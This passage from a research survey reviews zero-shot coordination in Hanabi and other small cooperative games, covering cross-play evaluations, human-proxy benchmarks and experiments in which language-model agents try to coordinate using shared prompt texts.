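Independent Q-learning trains each agent's predictions separately. A value decomposition network adds the agents' predictions and trains the sum to match the team's reward.

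In Yu and colleagues' experiments, other-play lowered the average score with all three base learners. The drop was little larger than the measurement error for two of them and about twice the error for SAD. But SAD with other-play scored 15.32 in one paper and 11.35 in another, even though the first paper's population had more varied networks.

Each average comes from pairing agents within one set-up, so the scores do not measure how well agents from different rows would play together. An other-play agent trained with SAD might do better or worse with one trained with independent PPO than either does with agents from its own set-up.

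Agreeing to use other-play is evidently not enough in Hanabi, because it leaves the base learner open. Designers could agree on the learner too, but the two highest scores also depend on an auxiliary task specific to Hanabi, predicting which cards are playable. Designers who choose their algorithm before they know the game could not have agreed on this task. Without it, the highest other-play score in the table is 15.32.

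The designers could adopt a more general rule, such as "also train the network to predict facts that matter for its next move". Each designer would have to decide which facts matter in Hanabi, and nobody has tested whether designers working independently would choose compatible facts. The results in Yokai suggest that designers may not need to agree on small details if they use the same base learner, but those results don't cover agents with different base learners.

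### Partners from other algorithms

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, proposed measuring how agents do with partners from outside their own algorithm. They distinguish three scores:

- *Intra-algorithm cross-play* pairs an agent with others from separate runs of its own algorithm. This is the usual test.
- *Inter-algorithm cross-play* pairs it with agents from every other algorithm in a chosen pool.
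- *One-sided cross-play* pairs an agent designed for strangers with agents that were not.

The pool held 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms. Each of the 16,384 pairings played 2,500 games, almost 41 million in total. The partners in the one-sided test came from independent Q-learning, value decomposition networks and SAD.

The paper also introduced a training method, Any-Play, in which the two players have different roles. At the start of each game, one player receives a random number that sets which of several styles it should play in. The other player must cooperate without seeing the number. Both earn the usual reward plus a bonus that is higher when the second player can infer the style, which encourages the first player to keep its styles distinct. Only the second player takes part in the tests.

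These are the average scores for six of the nine algorithms:

| Training | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
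| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-belief learning scored best when its agents were paired with others trained by the same algorithm, and worst when they were paired with agents from other algorithms. Lucas and Allen attribute this to its runs all arriving at one policy, which other algorithms are unlikely to find and which may not work well with theirs. Adding other-play to SAD with the auxiliary task raised the same-algorithm score by 4.4 points but did not improve the score with other algorithms.

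Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between same-algorithm and other-algorithm scores is only 0.24. It rises to about 0.95 if we leave out off-belief learning and recalculate from the published averages. For the other eight algorithms in this pool, then, the score with same-algorithm partners predicted the score with other partners very well.

The makeup of the pool may explain much of this pattern. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier research, 92 used value decomposition networks, and 74 of those also used SAD. Off-belief learning does not use SAD, so its agents were paired with few agents trained by similar methods, while most of the others were paired with many. Lucas and Allen warn that a pool can favour one class of algorithms and that scores from different pools are not comparable.

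Later results illustrate the warning. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), Hui, Yu and colleagues ran a one-sided test with 40 self-play agents, some of them trained with the auxiliary task. Their other-play agents scored 14.94 with their own kind and 13.48 in the one-sided test, more than twice Lucas and Allen's one-sided figure. Off-belief learning again had the largest difference, scoring 23.80 with its own kind and 3.80 in the one-sided test. Their own method, which trains an agent with a varied population of partners inside one network, scored 20.77 and 15.95.

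Hui and colleagues infer that off-belief learning lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. This criticism is fair if "stranger" means any unfamiliar agent, but the strict definition does not require success with self-play agents, which nobody designed to meet strangers. Cui and colleagues excluded such agents from their tests with unfamiliar partners because good self-play policies in Hanabi have little in common with policies suited to coordination.

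A low one-sided score can also be the partner's fault. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, correct for weak partners by dividing the agent's score with each partner by the score of a best response to that partner:

J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner)

A ratio near 1 means no agent could have done much better with that partner. But the ratio doesn't correct for unpredictable partners. In the lever game, the best response to a self-play agent pulls the same 1.0 lever as that agent and earns 1.0. A stranger has to guess which lever that is, so its ratio averages 1/9 at best.

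A partner's training is also only a rough guide to its behaviour. Yu and colleagues measured behavioural similarity directly, as the probability that an agent's test partner would choose the same action as its training partner, averaged over the situations that arise in play. They trained 30 self-play agents with three algorithms and tested all 900 combinations. Similarity correlated with score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the agent's algorithm.

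By this standard, an agent's most compatible unfamiliar partners are not always those trained with the same algorithm. Yu and colleagues' agents trained with value decomposition networks averaged 7.70 with each other and 9.97 with agents from the other two algorithms. Lucas and Allen's table shows the same pattern for SAD.

### Models of human players

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides four agents, called human proxies, that imitate people and serve as a standard substitute for them in Hanabi. Two are for the two-player game and two for the three-player game.

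The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live, whose players follow a published collection of conventions. Training had two stages. First, a network learned to predict the human player's next move. Such clones often fail in positions that their data do not cover, and the three-player clones scored zero in about 70% of their games. The second stage therefore improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play:

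L = (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D(clone, proxy)

L_PPO is the usual training loss, which falls as play improves. D measures how far the proxy's choices differ from the clone's, and λ sets the balance between the two. After this stage, the proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. When playing with copies of themselves, they averaged 22.6 to 23.0 points in two-player games and 20.9 to 21.2 in three-player games.

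Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies cooperated well with the original clones, except in games that collapsed completely. In games held out of training, the two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones did, and the human move was among their four most likely choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

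These checks compare the proxies with records of people playing with other people, so they do not show how people respond to an unfamiliar AI partner. Dizdarević and colleagues leave direct tests with human players to future research.

The challenge's rules are meant to stop designers from fitting their agents to the test. Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the human games. They keep the proxies on their own server, and entrants must register an experiment before they receive a key for a single evaluation of 1,000 games. In a second, optional part of the challenge, agents predict human moves.

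The table shows some of the first two-player results:

| Agent | Human data used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with independent PPO | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human proxies | Full data set | 22.76 | 23 |

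Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents from various stages of training, in this case 144 partners from 36 runs.

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without using any human games. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player agents trained with off-belief learning, so this result covers only the two-player game. Other-play's mean score was well below its median (12.87 against 18 with three players), which suggests that it usually played reasonably well but lost many games outright.

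The result is much higher than off-belief learning's scores of 1.0 and 3.80 in the one-sided tests, and higher than the 16.76 that level 4 scored with Clone Bot in 2021. Clone Bot had only the first stage of training, so some of the earlier loss may have come from its failures in unfamiliar positions. The two imitators also learned from players on different websites.

Compatible conventions may explain part of the success. Level 4 agents do much better with a partner that relies on colour hints than with one that relies on rank hints. If the players on hanab.live had developed a different style, the same agent might have scored lower.

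### Whether success carries over to people

Researchers have often treated success with same-algorithm partners as a step towards cooperation with people. Cui and colleagues call it a necessary step, and report that the improvements from their version of k-level reasoning carried over directly to a human-like bot. In 2021, Hu and colleagues found that off-belief agents improved from level 1 to level 4, both in cross-play and with Clone Bot. In the challenge, the method with very high cross-play scores also came first with the human proxies, which further supports this view.

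Comparisons between methods give the assumption less support. In the 2021 experiments, other-play did slightly better in cross-play than off-belief learning at level 1 and much better than k-level reasoning, but both methods clearly beat it when paired with Clone Bot.

Even within off-belief learning, scores in cross-play and with Clone Bot do not always rise together. In three-player Hanabi, level 2 agents did best with Clone Bot, averaging 14.09, although level 4 agents reached 23.02 in cross-play.

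In the 2020 test with real players, the self-play agent's teams usually lost all three lives, even though the agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed. By the usual standard, that score had made it look like a good partner for strangers.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of test with human results in Overcooked, the cooking game that preceded Overcooked V2. They ranked five training methods by their scores with people in two kitchens, then ranked them again with each kind of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical:

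| Artificial partners | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Models of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents with assigned preferences | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues proposed the agents in the last row themselves. Each agent earns the game's usual reward plus an extra reward or penalty for certain events, which gives it particular habits. The program then selects a set of partners that call for different responses. Rankings made with these partners matched the human rankings best, but with only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The modest result for human models in the second kitchen is another reason not to treat a ranking by human proxies as final, although the Hanabi proxies had more training than simple clones.

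Ordinary self-play came last in both kitchens with every set of partners tested. Tests with artificial partners may therefore be better at identifying methods that fail with strangers than at ranking those that do not fail.

This fits a reply researchers could make to the evidence against carry-over, that success with same-algorithm partners is necessary but not sufficient for success with people. Hu and colleagues considered high cross-play a necessary condition in 2020, after several methods had failed to achieve it. On this view, the self-play agent's poor results with people are no objection, because success with same-algorithm partners never guaranteed success with people.

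The evidence clearly supports the claim that high cross-play scores are not sufficient for coordinating with people, but the claim that they are necessary is harder to defend as a general rule. Suppose that each training run produces an agent with its own fixed code for sending signals, and that the agents cannot learn one another's codes. These agents will fail when paired with each other, but a person who can work out a partner's code over several rounds may still do well with any of them. High cross-play is a more plausible requirement when the game is short or the code is hard to learn, because the person then has little chance to adapt to the agent.

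## Language-model agents: partners who read the same words

Reinforcement-learning agents receive a game as numbers, which other-play can shuffle without removing anything the agents need. A language model receives text that calls two animals "cat" and "dog" and lists the legal moves in a particular order, and two models given the same text can both use those words to choose a move. The strict definition excludes this because it assumes that designers share no labels.

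The other assumptions also change. Language models usually play without training on the game, so designers have no separate training runs for it. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text, and may have picked up the same habits without anyone arranging it. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested whether such habits are enough to coordinate with an unknown partner.

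### Agents, games and pairings

Their study covers two ways of turning a language model into a player:

- A *text agent* receives a description of the game, its role and what has happened so far, and replies with one move.
- A *code agent* receives only the description and writes a Python program for each player, which together form a joint policy.

Each answer from a code agent contains two programs and corresponds to one training run. Hayler and colleagues scored pairs of programs from the same answer (self-play), from separate answers by the same model (between samples), and from different models (between models). Text agents played with another instance of the same model or with a different model.

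The study used nine small games. One is Cat and Dog, the signalling game from the off-belief learning paper, and two are ten-round variants of it in which players can settle on a code as they go. Two are versions of a card game called Tiny Hanabi, two are about taking turns on a fragile bridge or in a narrow tunnel, and two are about choosing matching options.

The code agents were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Because of cost, only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games as text agents, each only with copies of itself, though more models played Cat and Dog.

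The instructions explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score. The code agents' instructions also warned that incompatible conventions often cause failure. Even so, both text agents failed in 4% to 53% of episodes in seven of the nine games. Failure meant a very low score, such as 0 or less in Cat and Dog.

### Opposite signals that both seem natural

In Cat and Dog, Alice can show Bob the animal for a safe 5 points, or signal with the light and risk losing 10 to earn 10.

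In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but chose "light on" for the cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 treated the light as a warning, called "light on" for the dog the natural convention, and did not consider opting out.

Gemini used its code consistently enough to coordinate with itself, but did poorly with other models. Most of the others had no working code. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played safely by showing the animal when they played Alice and opting out when they played Bob and saw only the light.

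The written reasoning suggests that agents chose a code to avoid the penalty for showing the animal and justified the choice afterwards. They may have failed to notice that no shared code existed, or may have reasoned poorly about how a partner would read the signal. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

### Playing with a copy

A model with a stable idea of the natural code should do better if it knows that its partner is a copy. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the text agents that the same model was playing both roles. The agents then behaved as if they shared a code with their copies, although they did not. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both cats and dogs. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from showing a dog more than 95% of the time to around 50%. As Bob, they also guessed more often.

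In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got better results with the same information. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play single-round games without communication. They scored the results from 0, the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, to 1, the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four.

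The other 11 models were smaller and had openly available weights. Several scored below −0.5 in games where players had to choose different actions, although they did well at matching. Copies that reason alike tend to pick the same option, which helps them match but makes it harder to take different roles. In games between teams where each agent had three actions, most of these models scored below the equilibrium.

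The difference between the two studies may come from the games. In a matching game, copies only need to have the same favourite option. In Cat and Dog, they have different tasks, and Bob must read Alice's signal the way she meant it. Sinishaw and colleagues also compared their models with an equilibrium, not with the same models playing without being told that their partner was a copy, so we can't tell from their scores whether knowing this helped.

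### Words as shared labels

In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds a card, 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making their own. If both choose B, the team earns a safe 8. It can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to reveal their card.

In a symmetric version of the game, players can use A for 1 and C for 2, or the reverse, and either convention works. Methods that ignore labels take the safe option, which scores 8. The code agents mostly paired A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and averaged 9.53 even when the partners were different models.

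In the original version, only one code always earns 10, and it goes against the alphabet, with C for card 1 and A for card 2. Some agents found it, while others kept to alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, used A for card 1 and B for card 2 in one run. The between-model average was 6.48, lower than the 8 that needed no code at all. The table gives the code agents' average scores:

| Game | Safe policy | Self-play | Between samples | Between models |
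|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Cat and Dog, ten rounds | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |

Text agents did not benefit from the alphabet in the same way. In the symmetric game, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each failed about 20% of the time when paired with copies of themselves.

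An ordering rule also fails if agents disagree about how to sort. In Cat and Dog, many code agents put cat before dog and on before off, so turning the light on meant "cat". Others read off and on as 0 and 1, so turning it on meant "dog". Alphabetical order would also put "off" first. In the ten-round game, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, so a square meant "blue". Gemini 3 Pro sorted them alphabetically, so a circle meant "blue".

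Translation can reverse alphabetical order. In English, *cat* comes before *dog*, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent with the German description could misread one with the English description even if both sorted alphabetically. Hayler and colleagues tested individual models on a German version, and their choices changed although the payoffs had not. For example, Qwen3-14B ended the game early more often when playing as Alice.

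Meaning can also favor a different choice than the payoffs do. In another test, one lever paid 1.01, more than any other, and a different lever carried a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the 1.01 lever, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and the other models alternated between the two. Either rule would work if everyone followed it. Without the arrow, the payoff alone would have singled out a lever.

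The arrow is a focal point, but people and models do not always notice the same things. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Asked to match a partner's choice among five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose money, and two people's answers would match about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate, and two of their answers would match about 54% of the time. Asked to guess which year a partner had chosen from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people named 2000, while many models picked 1979, the only prime number.

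Models also tended to pick the first option, although the order was random. This helps them coordinate only if both agents see the options in the same order. Models from the same family agreed more than a mixed group did, so a model's good score with others in its family may overstate how well it coordinates with unfamiliar partners.

The developer may matter less in some coordination games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers with randomised option labels and found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. But many of the games had several rounds, so the models could adapt to one another. The models differed far more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, with cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Zero-shot coordination removes that incentive by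 giving both players the same reward.

Text agents came closest to people in Hint-Guess. In this game, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must hint at it by showing one of their own. Hayler and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast on four kinds of hint. For three of them, the models always gave the hint a person would give, and for the hardest they did so 94% of the time. Code agents did poorly because they relied on sorting and position.

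Relying on a human convention can also cause mistakes when a partner isn't following it. In a small version of Hanabi, GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini 3 Pro was following the Good Touch Principle, under which players hint only at cards that will be played. But Gemini's hint also applied to a useless card, which GPT-5.2 played, losing the team's only life.

### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning does not reliably help. In Cat and Dog, raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its average score from 3.23 to 0.86. Aharon and colleagues also found no clear benefit from more reasoning on their matching questions. On related tests of reasoning about other agents' beliefs, *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that the leading reasoning models at the time did significantly worse than older ones.

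Hayler and colleagues later measured how often three newer text agents showed the animal as Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Extra reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 greatly, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which showed it about 75% of the time. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, and its results are not a firm basis for predicting how they would do.

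Evidence from Overcooked, a richer game, is more encouraging. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language-model agents kept their performance with unfamiliar partners, while reinforcement-learning agents got much worse. Hayler and colleagues object that research on such games often relies on specialised software around the model, which independent developers are unlikely to have in common.

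In full Hanabi, the best of the cited language-model agents average around 15 points between models. They had help from programmed deductions and kept their points after losing all their lives. The best reinforcement-learning methods score above 24 under stricter rules.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

Designers of language-model agents could agree on a short set of instructions instead of a learning algorithm. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. It states general principles without mentioning any particular game, and each developer adds it to their agent's prompt.

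The first version, written by hand, tells the agent to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. It gives two tests for spotting one: whether an equivalent code could replace the signals, and whether the players, if interchangeable, could swap roles. The agent must also judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential.

An automated search produced the second version. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to candidate texts, and a critic program revised policies written by Grok 4.1 Fast to comply with each text. The search tested the policies in Cat and Dog and the bridge game, and kept the texts whose policies did best in cross-play between samples. The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible ways the partner might interpret them, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers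 one particular unstated reason.

With the handwritten text, failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Both were text agents playing with themselves. The table shows five of the games, with results before and after adding the text:

| Game | Grok failures | Grok score | GPT-5.2 failures | GPT-5.2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
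| Cat and Dog, ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 95.80 → 50.00 | 16% → 0% | 82.71 → 50.00 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Fragile bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.69 → −15.86 | 10% → 10% | −13.00 → −13.72 |

Among the games in which failures fell, the average score rose in only three for Grok and two for GPT-5.2. In the bridge game, Grok's score improved although it failed more often, because waiting too long lowers the score much less than a collapse does.

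The drawback is clearest in the ten-round game. After each round the players learn which answer was correct, so they can work out a code and earn 10 points per round from then on. With the text in their prompts, both models took the safe 5 points every round. Their total of 50 counted as success because the failure threshold was 49.5, even though the text cut Grok's score by almost half. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness.

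Language models can form useful conventions. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested pairs in a communication game. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate while using shorter messages, but pairs of one person and one model did not. When the researchers prompted the models to write more like people, the messages became as short as those between people, but accuracy was still lower.

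The handwritten text worked very well between models in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations, including each model with itself. The average score was 3.3 without the text, and every combination scored 5 with it. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average only to 4.3, though each combination played just five games.

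Code agents gained less. Their average score between models rose from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog, but fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in symmetric Tiny Hanabi, where the text discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked well. When Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, the learned text helped it more than the handwritten one did. The learned text also brought modest gains when different models' programs played together.

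### An idea or a convention?

Treutlein and colleagues' revised definition lets designers agree on high-level ideas but not on implementation details. An arbitrary convention can be written in plain words and apply to many games, the same two features that make a coordination-friendly definition look like a high-level idea. For example, "Sort all the options alphabetically in English and match them in order" mentions no game, but it could earn 10 in Cat and Dog if both agents applied it to the same words. A partner who had not seen that text would have no reason to expect the code.

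A better test is whether the advice still works when the partner has not read it. In Cat and Dog, showing the animal passes this test because it earns 5 with any Bob who names what he sees. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Alice without any shared text, showed the animal and scored 5 with all four partners. In this game, the handwritten text works more like general advice about caution than a private agreement.

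This may not hold in other games. Agents with the same text may disagree about which conventions are arbitrary, and one agent may abandon a convention that the other still uses. This could explain why code agents with the text scored below the safe 8 in symmetric Tiny Hanabi.

The automated search also has no safeguard against private agreements. It selects texts by their cross-play scores, so it could select an alphabetical rule that scored well in the training games. Treutlein and colleagues raised the same objection to their own tie-breaking method. The text the search found contains no such rule, but the agents that succeeded with it all read the same wording. Under the revised definition, developers would agree on the principle and each write their own instructions, and the test would be whether their agents still coordinate.
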